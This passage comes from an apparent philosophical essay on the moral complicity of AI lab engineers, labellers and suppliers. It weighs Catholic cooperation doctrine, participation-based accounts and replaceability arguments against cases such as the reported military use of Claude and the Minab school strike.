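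A data labeller usually intends only to earn a living. A labeller who does not know which lab the labels are for, and cannot practically find out, lacks the knowledge that Lepora and Goodin require for complicity in anything the lab does. One who does know is still easy to replace and may have no other work, and so has a strong reason to stay, like Grisez's man of sixty. A well-paid specialist who writes model answers on weapons design for a customer they distrust cannot plead ignorance or need. When the contractor exploits the labellers, their labour is part of the process that wrongs them, but that does not make them complicit in it, as in Grisez's example of Jesus carrying the cross.

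### Exploited labellers and pirated books

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Kenyan labellers working for Sama, a contractor to OpenAI, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a safety filter to detect such material. A safety researcher who orders labels on those terms is closer to the exploitation than a training engineer who never deals with the contractor, even though the researcher's work protects users.

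Whether a person who orders labels cooperates formally depends on what they intend the order to achieve. Some buyers would willingly pay more if the contractor passed the money on to the workers. These buyers cooperate materially, but they can usually reduce the wrong by writing fair pay and psychological care into the contract, so it is hard to find a proportionate reason for not doing so. Other buyers choose a contractor for its cheap labels, knowing that the labels are cheap because the workers have no choice. These buyers can stay within budget only if the exploitation continues. They are like Grisez's Christine, who found prostitution repugnant but needed the escorts to do their part.

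An engineer who joins the lab two years later and trains a model on the old labels cannot help the contractor underpay the workers, because it has already done so. Kaveny calls this kind of use appropriation and presents it as the mirror image of cooperation. A cooperator does something that another person uses to commit a wrong, whereas an appropriator uses what another person's wrong has produced for a project of their own, which may be a good one. The appropriator gave the wrongdoer no help, so there is little point in asking how close or how necessary the help was. It makes more sense to ask whether the appropriator approves of the wrong, whether using its results gives anyone a reason to repeat it, and whether the appropriator comes to treat such wrongs as a normal source of supply.

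Pirated books can involve both appropriation and cooperation. Suppose that a lab's staff download thousands of books from a site that shares them illegally. If the copying wrongs the authors, those staff are principals in it. An engineer who joins later, finds the books in the training data and uses them appropriates that earlier wrong. But if the lab still refuses to pay money it owes the authors, that refusal is a present wrong, and an engineer who helps hide where the data came from is cooperating in it. Similarly, if a contractor exploited workers to produce a batch of data labels, using that batch is appropriation, while ordering more from the contractor on the same terms contributes to further exploitation.

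Deleting the files does not remove their influence from a trained model. Everyone who later improves or uses the model, including a hospital, appropriates the wrong to some extent. If appropriation were always a grave fault, hardly anyone could use the technology. The Vatican's advice to parents about vaccines suggests a more reasonable standard, which is that people in serious need may use what exists while pressing for an alternative. Parents can do little more than write letters, but a lab's engineers can ask what is in the data, argue for paying the people it came from, and refuse to plan the next model around the same practice.

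### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead.

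Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence so that officers can plan strikes quickly. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven also takes in data from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war.

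*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg about how the school became a target. American databases had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years. Walls had apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and the school had its own website. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old record was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is not clear why. Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from any such team reviewed the site before the launch.

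Accounts differ on how much the software was to blame for the attack. The officials blamed overreliance on Maven, bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources blame people who worked from old information. President Trump at first blamed Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by recklessly attacking despite being aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

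Claude's role, if any, is unknown. Fortune (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in its attack on Iran, and Futurism cites New York Times sources who said Claude works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Neither report shows that Claude helped prepare the Minab target. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that he did not know what role Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late September.

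Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic or Palantir wanted missiles to hit a school, and a tool for choosing military targets has failed if it selects a school. So their staff did not cooperate formally in the children's deaths. If the UN mission is right, there was a principal wrong, committed by the people who ordered or approved the strike without doing what they could to verify the target.

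The rest depends on the missing facts. If Claude had no part in preparing the target, Anthropic's engineers did not help with this strike in that way, though they may have helped with others. If an analyst relied on a summary by Claude that repeated the old record's mistake, then whoever adapted Claude for such work cooperated materially and fairly closely, although Palantir's software and several officers' decisions came between their work and the strike. The training engineer would be much further away, because they improved a model that other people use for thousands of unrelated purposes.

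Claude could also have contributed without processing the Minab file. The UN mission describes a failure to verify, and Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening assault left less time for additional confirmations. Software that cuts hours of target work to minutes makes such a pace possible. Commanders could have used the saved hours to check the target list, but they used them to strike more targets. That free decision came between the engineers' work and the deaths, but the engineers could have foreseen it because Palantir developed Maven to speed up analysis and decisions.

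After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. If Palantir's engineers could have built the functions earlier, and knew that officers were trusting Maven to do such checks, their omission looks like what the Pontifical Academy for Life called passive cooperation. But passive cooperation requires a duty to prevent the wrong, and people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data.

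Engineers are to blame only for what they knew or should have known when they did the work. A careful decision will not become careless if the Pentagon later publishes proof that Claude helped to select the school. Such proof matters more for what the engineers do next. A defence engineer who reads that the model may have contributed to such a strike cannot tell whether the reasons for continuing are strong enough, and so ought to ask for the records. Continuing without asking is harder to excuse than the original help. Oderberg's advice to play safe would mean holding back from similar work until someone answers.

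Amodei argued that the use did not cross the company's red lines because "a human made that final call, not Claude," as Amnesty International USA quotes him. This may well be true, and it helps to identify the principal. But it does not show that Anthropic was not complicit, since someone else makes the final call in every case of complicity. The human decision puts some distance between the company and the strike, and how much depends on whether the officers examined the target or merely approved what the program recommended.

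### Anthropic's refusals and the theologians' brief

When the war began, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic accepted this except for the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human oversight. In late February it complained that new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing those uses, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the military had no interest in either.

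The argument was partly about who would decide in an emergency. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked at a meeting whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile. The official said that Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company, and that this answer was poorly received. Trump then directed federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic, and the company sued on 9 March, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026).

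By refusing, Anthropic tried to keep itself and its defence engineers out of proximate cooperation in two kinds of act. Contract terms matter more here than for the public app, because a lab may be unable to monitor how a customer uses a model on a classified network. But the two exceptions do not cover the surveillance of foreigners, or an air strike that an officer approves after a few minutes with Maven. On the facts reported so far, the Minab strike fell under neither exception.

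The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asks why, given Anthropic's seemingly principled stand, the military used Claude to attack Iran with lethal autonomous weapons. "Autonomous" is the wrong word if officers approved the strikes, as Amodei maintains. The criticism is stronger when applied to the rule requiring approval, which may make very little difference in practice if an officer has almost no time to consider each target.

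Fourteen Catholic scholars supported Anthropic in a brief dated 16 March to the federal appeals court in Washington (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They argue that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. Anyone applying the doctrine of cooperation needs to have made that kind of judgement first. The scholars do not discuss formal or material cooperation, although one of them, Julie Hanlon Rubio, has traced the doctrine back to the confessional.

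Their case against mass surveillance starts from privacy, which they grant is not an absolute right. They argue that private communication exists for the good of human relationships, and that a government which collects it for other ends treats people as objects. They also appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made by the smallest and most local body competent to make them. Mass surveillance gives a remote central authority the power to judge people whose daily lives it knows nothing about.

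The theologians base their argument about weapons on the rules for fighting justly. Someone must judge whether the force is proportionate to a legitimate military goal, and whether the people in danger are combatants. The theologians hold that these judgements require practical wisdom, which only a human being can exercise, and are "not mere pattern matching". They conclude that an autonomous weapon could never meet these conditions. They add that such weapons obscure who is responsible and speed up decisions that are already too fast.

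Anthropic's objection, as Amodei states it, is that today's systems are not reliable enough, whereas the theologians would oppose even perfectly reliable autonomous weapons. Suppose a defence engineer spends a year making Claude dependable enough to choose human targets by itself. The project could remove Anthropic's objection. If the theologians are right, though, the project's purpose is an act that is always wrong. The engineer intends that act, because the project fails unless the weapon selects people to attack, so the cooperation is formal and no salary or military advantage could justify it.

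The theologians' argument is less convincing for some weapons than for others. A system that shoots down an incoming nuclear missile does not have to tell soldiers from civilians, so the case the Pentagon put to Amodei is one where the argument is weakest. Arguably, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area known to hold only enemy tanks has also made the required judgements already. In a town, the facts may change after the launch, so the commander cannot make those judgements in advance. Human involvement is not enough, however. At Minab, people had the opportunity to judge whether the building was a military target, and they relied on a record that was years out of date.

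On 25 May, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching. It concerns "preserving the human person in the age of artificial intelligence". According to Wikipedia's article on it, the pope presented it in person at the Vatican, and AI experts attended, including Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah.

Olah's presence did not help anyone train a model or plan a strike, so the Vatican did not cooperate in either by having him there. The more serious worry is scandal, in the theologians' sense. A Catholic engineer with doubts about military work might take the occasion as a sign that the Church approves of Anthropic, less than three months after Minab and with Claude's role still unknown. The Vatican could reasonably reply that it must meet the people who build these systems if it hopes to influence them. The scholars who wrote to the court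 had guarded against the same misunderstanding by saying that they supported Anthropic on two particular questions, not out of "any general partiality" to the company.

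## Accounts that ground complicity in taking part

If a lab would have trained the same model by the same date without a particular engineer, it is hard to say what that engineer contributed to any harm the model does. The Catholic doctrine treats such help as contingent and therefore easier to justify. Some secular philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a difference the engineer made, because people can be answerable for a wrong simply by taking part in it.

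### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of *Complicity*, holds everyone who took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 accountable for the firestorm. About 8,000 airmen flew in the raids, which killed tens of thousands of people. Kutz considers the raids inhumane and strategically worthless. There were so many bombers that the city would have burned just as badly without any one of them. Each crewman could therefore truthfully tell the survivors that he had not caused their suffering. If that were an excuse, none of the airmen would be accountable.

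Kutz avoids this result with his Complicity Principle, under which people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in the wrong those others do or the harm they cause. An online summary, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, quotes him as adding that this holds "independently of the actual difference I make". Under this principle, each crewman is accountable for the whole firestorm, not just an eight-thousandth of it.

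Participating, in this sense, means acting on a "participatory intention", which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Kutz calls this a "threshold condition". Anyone who meets it is accountable, but meeting it doesn't settle what they owe. The crewmen owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war, while someone who was at home in Iowa at the time owes none of this.

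A training engineer who wants only a salary and interesting problems still has a participatory intention. A crewman might have flown out of patriotism or for fear of a court martial, but in either case he meant to do his part in the raid. Similarly, the salary explains why the engineer does the job, but what they are doing is making a training run more efficient, which makes sense only as part of a joint effort to produce a model. If the lab threw the work away, the engineer would still get paid but would have failed at the task.

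Identifying the project the engineer is taking part in is harder. If building such models at the present speed is reckless, then the group does wrong by building them, and the engineer participates in that wrong. The engineer shares no project with a thief who later misuses the model. Military use falls between these cases. The defence engineer works with officers on choosing targets. The training engineer, who may dislike the contract, can say that the lab took on that project without them. A critic could reply that the lab's project was always to sell models to any paying customer, including armies. The Complicity Principle alone does not determine which description is right.

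Kutz's principle also does not distinguish the training engineer from the safety researcher, since both intend to do their part in producing the model. Under the Catholic doctrine, any cooperation by the researcher in reckless development is at most material, because the researcher wants to prevent harm. On Kutz's view, the engineer and the researcher are both complicit and can differ only in what they owe as a result.

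Suppliers are easier to classify. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Kutz (2000) Complicity (3) Acting Together*, quotes an example in which two partners plan a bank robbery. One recruits a driver, who knows there will be a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked the customer's police record but didn't. The robbers kill a guard, and Kutz asks who counts among the "they" who robbed the bank. By his test, the driver took part in a robbery, even if he was mistaken about which kind. The dealer didn't take part, so he is at fault only for his own carelessness. A chip designer whose processors go to hundreds of customers is like the dealer, and may not even have been careless. A designer who tunes a processor for a particular lab's training runs is more like the driver.

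Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues for a wider version of the principle, under which people are blameworthy for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it, whether or not they actually contribute anything. This version would apply to an engineer who thinks only about their own piece of code but knows what the code is for.

### Bazargan-Forward on acting for others

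Bazargan-Forward thinks that most accomplices are liable in the ordinary way, because they culpably helped to cause a harm. He needs another basis for liability when a wrong has more helpers than it requires. In his main example, a villain asks the criminals of a city for money to hire an assassin. Hundreds of them send small donations, which add up to far more than the assassin's fee. One donor's money may go unused, yet that donor seems liable for the murder.

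He argues that the villain has made the donors a promise, which they accept by paying. They would have grounds to complain if the villain spent the money on something else. The villain is therefore acting on their behalf, and each donor answers for what the villain foreseeably does to carry out the plan. The donors are liable because they authorized the villain, regardless of what effect their money had.

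Bazargan-Forward's second example is meant to separate authority from causation completely. A disabled person asks a friend to clean up their front yard. While out on an errand, the friend passes an untidy yard and cleans it because they can't stand the mess, not knowing that it is the yard they were asked to clean. While cleaning, the friend recklessly damages a neighbour's orchids. Bazargan-Forward holds that the person who made the request must help pay for the orchids, although the request played no part in the friend's decision to clean the yard. This is less convincing than the assassination example, because the friend was acting on a personal dislike of mess, whereas the donors wanted the murder and paid for it.

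On this account, an ordinary job does not make the engineer answerable for the lab's decisions, because the lab authorises the engineer to act for it and not the other way round. That authorisation makes the lab answerable for the engineer's mistakes. An investor who puts in money because the lab has promised to build the most powerful model first is much more like the donors. Staff who sign a letter urging the board to press ahead also come close. But Bazargan-Forward adds that people who cooperate towards a common end can each become liable for what the others do, so two engineers who agree to divide up a training run may each have to answer for the other's half.

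### Gardner and the arms dealer

Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that a person must make a difference to be complicit. Principals make a difference directly, and accomplices do so by affecting what principals do. He agrees with the rule in English law that assistance must actually help the principal. Someone who offers a burglar tools that never reach him has attempted to assist, and may well have acted wrongly, but is not an accomplice to the burglary. Gardner would presumably say the same of the donor whose money stayed in the barrel.

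Wrongdoers sometimes use help they don't need. A burglar uses a borrowed crowbar, though he would have got in without it. Gardner explains how the lender still makes a difference by comparing him to an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. The total number of weapons sold may stay the same. But the dealer has added his own sales and displaced a competitor's, and he is responsible for his own in a way that he is not for the competitor's. He can justify his sales by pointing to the ones he displaced only if he went into the business to prevent them, which hardly any arms dealers did.

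If Gardner is right, an engineer who took a job for the money cannot defend it by pointing out that someone less careful would otherwise have had it. An engineer who took the job for that reason can offer this defence, though it may fail.

A sceptic will say that Gardner keeps the word "difference" only by changing its meaning, since the householder loses the same jewellery whoever owned the crowbar. The objection has some force, because Gardner and Kutz both hold people answerable for help that didn't change the outcome. They disagree mainly about help that never takes effect. Suppose an engineer spends a year on a training method that the lab drops, and the lab then trains a dangerous model some other way. On Kutz's view the engineer took part in the project, but on Gardner's the engineer only tried to help. They may disagree even less about criminal law, where Kutz has argued that an accomplice's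 help need only be potentially causal.

### Lepora and Goodin's ladder

Lepora and Goodin also require only a potential contribution. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online account of their framework, illustrates this with two assassins. The first kills the target, so the second, a back-up, never fires. The back-up is still complicit, because the second shot could easily have been needed. An engineer whose work turned out to be unnecessary may be complicit for the same reason.

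The framework ranks people by how deeply they are involved. The least involved contribute nothing to the wrong but tacitly assent to it, forgive it, or are socially or physically close to the wrongdoers. Any of them can become complicit if this encourages the wrong, as when criminals offend again because they know a neighbour won't report them.

Contributors come next, and they include collaborators, who go along with someone else's plan. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is a collaborator, though a blameless one. Co-principals, who plan or carry out the wrong together, are at the top.

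*Digital complicity* (2018) applies this ladder to technology. A researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm contributes to its later abuse, and may or may not be to blame. An engineer who helps build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal is a collaborator. Consultants who customise and install a tracking database for an oppressive regime are on the top rung, as co-principals in the harm to the innocent people it tracks. This judgment is harsher than the Catholic doctrine would be on a consultant who hated the regime and was only earning a fee. It suggests that a defence engineer who tailors a targeting system for an unjust war is also a co-principal.

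Lepora and Goodin hold that helpers can be blamed only if they knew or should have known that they were contributing to a wrong. People who avoided thinking about the harm can meet this condition. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former vice-president at Facebook, said in a public interview that he and his colleagues had told one another there probably weren't any serious unintended consequences, but in the back of their minds they "kind of knew something bad could happen". *Digital complicity* concludes that Facebook was complicit in spreading propaganda, even though the company never intended it, because negligent ignorance is no excuse. It counts an individual employee as complicit only if their own work contributed in some possible course of events.

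### The formula, with invented numbers

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula for blame as follows:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- CB is complicit blameworthiness, the result.
- RF is the responsibility factor. It depends on how voluntarily the helper acted, whether they knew they were contributing, and whether they knew that the principal act was wrong.
- BF is the badness of the principal wrong.
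- CF is the contribution factor. It depends on how central the help is, how close it comes to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether anyone can reverse it, and when it occurs. It also depends on the helper's part in the planning and how readily they go along with the plan.
- SP is the extent to which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

Suppose, for this example, that frontier development at the present pace is reckless. The numbers below are invented and run from 0 to 1. The three ingredients of RF are multiplied, which is only one way to combine them.

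| | Training engineer | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge of contributing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge that it is wrong | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| RF | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| BF | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CF | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SP | 0.2 | 0 |
| CB | 0.22 | 0.016 |

The training engineer could easily work elsewhere, half believes the critics, and partly wants the lab to go ahead. The first half of the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.12, and the second gives 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. The chip designer has only a vague idea of what the labs are doing and does not share their aims, so the second half is zero. By this formula, the engineer is about fourteen times as blameworthy as the chip designer.

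That figure is unreliable because other inputs are also defensible. Someone else might point out that labs cannot train frontier models without advanced chips, and raise the designer's contribution to 0.4. They might add that chip designers read the same news as everyone else, and give the designer the same RF as the engineer. The designer's score would then be 0.16. If the engineer would be glad to see the lab slow down, the engineer's SP falls to zero and their score to 0.12, which makes the designer more blameworthy than the engineer.

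Oddly, the badness of the wrong also has no effect on the second half of the formula. If BF fell from 0.8 to 0.05, making the wrong a petty one, the engineer in the table would keep about half of the original blame. A person who cheered the lab on from home would also get a positive score, despite having contributed nothing. So the test for contribution has to come first. After that, the formula is most useful when two people disagree about an engineer, since they can use it to find out whether they differ about what the engineer knew, how much the work mattered or how bad the wrong is.

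### Knowing help and purposeful help in law

For technology companies, much depends on whether judges consider knowing that a customer is doing wrong enough for liability. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Turkey sued social media companies under a law covering anyone who aids terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

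The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that aiding means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family had alleged that the Islamic State group used the platforms and that the companies did little to stop it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that this was not enough to make the companies liable. If a criminal misused a lab's public app, the lab would probably make the same defence, although Justice Jackson stressed in a concurrence that the ruling was narrow.

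A company that builds something for one customer is in a different position. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999, sued the networking company Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. They alleged that engineers in the United States had designed a surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to identify Falun Gong members online, that officials used it to find members and then tortured them, and that engineers in San Jose continued to support and upgrade the system. Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it doesn't customise products to facilitate repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*.

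In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead, holding that knowing assistance is enough for liability if it has a substantial effect on the wrong. American appeals courts disagree on this point. Cisco (2025) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether "mere knowledge rather than purpose" suffices, but Religion Clause (2026) reported that the Court took up only the prior question of whether victims can sue over aiding at all.

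In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six to three that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover people who merely aid torture. Only Justice Sotomayor disagreed with the outcome on that point.

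The plaintiffs therefore lost without any court deciding whether their allegations were true, and the Supreme Court left open whether knowledge is enough. The majority's reasons concerned the powers of Congress and the risks to foreign policy, so they do not morally excuse an engineer who builds a system like the one alleged. The plaintiffs had not sued any of the San Jose engineers, so even a trial would have clarified little about the liability of ordinary staff.

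### Is everyone complicit?

Someone who pays for a chatbot every month helps fund the next model, and so perhaps does a pensioner whose savings include shares in a chip company. If taking part is enough for complicity, these accounts seem to imply that much of the population is complicit along with the training engineer, which would make the charge too broad to be very useful.

Kutz can answer that most users lack the intention to take part. They want help with a letter, and would be just as happy if the lab never trained another model. This reply does not cover a shareholder who votes for faster development or a subscriber who pays to support the lab. Lawson cannot use the reply as it stands, because a user who has read the warnings and pays anyway knows where the money goes. Lawson would have to argue that paying for a product is not participating in its manufacture.

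Bazargan-Forward responds to a similar objection, that merely accepting a promise is too slight an act to make someone answerable for what another person does. He says the relationship comes in degrees, and is stronger if the parties think of one as acting for the other, if more is at stake, and if the agreement is firmer. The weaker the relationship, the less a person is liable for a given harm and the fewer kinds of harm they are liable for. An early investor with a signed contract has a strong relationship with the lab, while someone who holds an index fund has no agreement with it. But if a lab is risking a catastrophe, even a loose agreement with it is a serious matter because of the stakes. Bazargan-Forward does not say how to weigh the looseness of an agreement against the size of the stakes.

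Gardner thinks that preventing wrongdoing is in principle everybody's business, which seems to make complicity spread even more widely. He limits it on the ground that people can usually prevent their own wrongs more easily than other people's. It would waste effort for every chatbot user to investigate how the lab tests its models, but an engineer who sits in the planning meetings is much better placed to act and so has less excuse for leaving it to others.

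Lepora and Goodin can accept that a great many people are complicit to a tiny degree. This isn't absurd, as long as nobody treats the subscriber and the head of training alike. But the two differ mostly in how much they contribute, how close they are to the decisions and what they could do instead. These are the causal facts that an appeal to participation was supposed to make unnecessary. Taking part may be enough to give an engineer something to answer for, but whether the engineer should resign depends on what would happen if they did.

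## The consequentialist account and the argument from replaceability

Suppose a training engineer resigns, someone else takes over within a month, and the lab releases the same model on the same day. A consequentialist would say that the resignation did not reduce the harm. Consequentialists judge a decision about a job by comparing what happens if the engineer takes it with what happens if they don't. Harm that happens either way may be terrible, but it gives the engineer no reason to choose one option over the other.

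On the consequentialist account, complicity is not a wrong beyond the harm the engineer adds. Kutz holds a bomber crewman at Dresden accountable for the whole firestorm because he took part in it, whereas a consequentialist asks how many more people died because he flew. Gardner holds that an arms dealer may defend himself by citing the sales he took from a competitor only if he entered the trade to prevent those sales. A consequentialist would allow that defense whatever the dealer's motive, because his motive doesn't change what happens to the people the guns are used against.

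The best argument for consequentialism here comes from the point of view of the people a dangerous model might kill. They have every reason to care how likely that is, and little reason to care which engineers didn't work on the model. If refusing a job would leave people in more danger, a consequentialist will say that the engineer who refuses is putting their own record ahead of other people's safety.

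Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, shows why comparing outcomes works better than dividing the total benefit among the contributors. A flood has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Four are already on their way. A fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If all five went to the mine, dividing the credit would give each of them twenty lives, which is more than ten, so the fifth should apparently join in. But the first four can save the miners without the fifth, so the ten others would die and no additional miners would be saved. Now suppose there are only four rescuers and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Dividing the credit gives that rescuer twenty-five lives for staying, which is fewer than fifty, yet if the rescuer leaves, all hundred miners die.

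The same reasoning can count heavily against people who do harm. If a disaster requires four engineers and none of them could be replaced, any one of them could prevent it by refusing, so each engineer's contribution is the whole disaster rather than a quarter of it.

Engineers can only go by what they have reason to believe. In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) distinguishes the act that would in fact turn out best from the act with the best expected results, where each possible result is weighted by its probability. He ties blame to what people had reason to expect, not to how things turned out.

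### MacAskill on harmful careers

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) applies this comparison to jobs. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, somebody else would take it and might save nine. Taking the job would then save only one additional life a week. If she instead took a lucrative job and gave most of her pay to good charities, almost all of that money would be extra, because the person she displaced would probably have donated very little.

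MacAskill extends the argument to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. The company's emissions harm everyone slightly, but her replacement would have caused at least as much pollution, so nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill thinks the poorest people in the world would all ask her to take it if they understood the situation.

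MacAskill is more cautious about a trader whose speculation makes wheat prices more volatile. Her trades harm different people than her replacement's would have, so some people can truthfully say that they suffered because of her. He thinks the job can still be the better choice if the harm is a side effect and she does less of it than her replacement would. If she does as much harm or more, her donations must do far more good than her trading does harm, since saving 101 people would not justify killing 100 others.

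The training engineer is probably more like the trader. A different engineer would produce a slightly different model at a slightly different time, and different criminals would use it against different victims.

MacAskill ranks careers by how much reason an altruist has to choose them, and he does not claim that anyone has a duty to take a harmful job. He excludes careers he calls "reprehensible," such as hit man or concentration camp guard, but counts working for an arms company as merely controversial. He tests the opposing view with the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler also reduced the harm by deliberately running his factories badly. He is therefore a better precedent for an engineer who limits the harm their work does than for one who makes training runs as efficient as possible and gives away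 half the salary.

The donations may also be too small. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre cites Allen, a Wall Street veteran, who estimates that people in the mortgage securitization industry would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the harm they caused. MacAskill could reply that this estimate covers a whole industry and that one replaceable banker added much less harm, but this reply depends on how replaceable the banker was.

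### Working out the difference

The basic calculation is short:

added harm = H − (p × R)

H is the harm the worker would do in the job, p is the chance that the employer would fill the post if the worker declined, and R is the harm the replacement would do.

In an invented example, a training engineer's work would do 10 units of harm. If the engineer turned down the job, there is an 80 percent chance that the lab would find someone else, who would be slightly less good at it and so do 9 units. The replacement's expected harm is 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 units, so the engineer adds 10 − 7.2, or 2.8. If nobody else could do the work, the engineer would add all 10. If the lab was certain to hire someone more reckless, who would do 12, the engineer would reduce the harm by 2 units by taking the job.

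A full comparison also includes how the engineer uses the job's pay and influence, and what the displaced candidate does instead. The numbers in this table are invented too.

| | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own work | +10 | 10 |
| Expected harm by a replacement | −7.2 | 2.8 |
| Harm the engineer's donations prevent, beyond what a replacement's would | −4 | −1.2 |
| A fault the engineer persuades the team to fix, which a replacement would have missed | −1 | −2.2 |
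| The displaced candidate joins another lab and adds 5 units there (0.8 × 5) | +4 | 1.8 |

The last row is weighted at 80 percent because the candidate would have had the job only if the lab had managed to fill it. If the candidate instead writes hospital software and prevents 5 units of harm, the last row becomes −4 and the total −6.2. Whether the engineer should take the job can therefore depend on what the candidate would do instead. The engineer's own alternatives matter as well. The table assumes that the engineer would otherwise do neither good nor harm, but if the engineer is giving up work that would have prevented 3 units of harm, the total rises from 1.8 to 4.8.

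A candidate who loses a job to another applicant will probably take a different job and displace somebody else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect" and argues that a proper analysis has to consider each step in the chain of replacements, but no applicant could follow such a chain very far.

The formula also measures the benefit of a safety researcher's work. If the researcher would prevent 10 units of harm, and there is the same 80 percent chance of a replacement who would prevent 9, the researcher's real contribution is 2.8 units. Anyone who uses replaceability to discount the training engineer's harm must also discount the safety researcher's good in the same way.

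### The limits that 80,000 Hours accepts

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill and Todd founded, did much to popularise the argument and later apologised for how it had presented it. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Todd writes that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He argues that an employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, and that the person who gets an offer is often much better than the runner-up. He adds that even if replaceability halves a large harm, the remaining harm is still large.

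80,000 Hours gives fuller advice in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which recommends against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even if it seems likely to do more good overall. Some of the reasons are consequentialist. Harmful work can damage the worker's reputation and character, and can make such jobs more acceptable to people who don't intend to do good with them. People who expect great benefits from a harmful act are usually too optimistic, especially if they stand to gain money or status from it. The article also gives weight to the chance that consequentialism is false. In a survey of 931 philosophers, fewer than a quarter accepted it or leaned towards it.

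The advice allows exceptions. Based on a rough reading of the literature, the article suggests that many people would permit a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times as large, though this ratio ranges from 10 to 1,000 depending on the person's moral theory. If the harm is only a side effect, a ratio between two and five may be enough. But if the ratio is below 100, the worker should also ask whether the people harmed have consented and whether anyone is being exploited.

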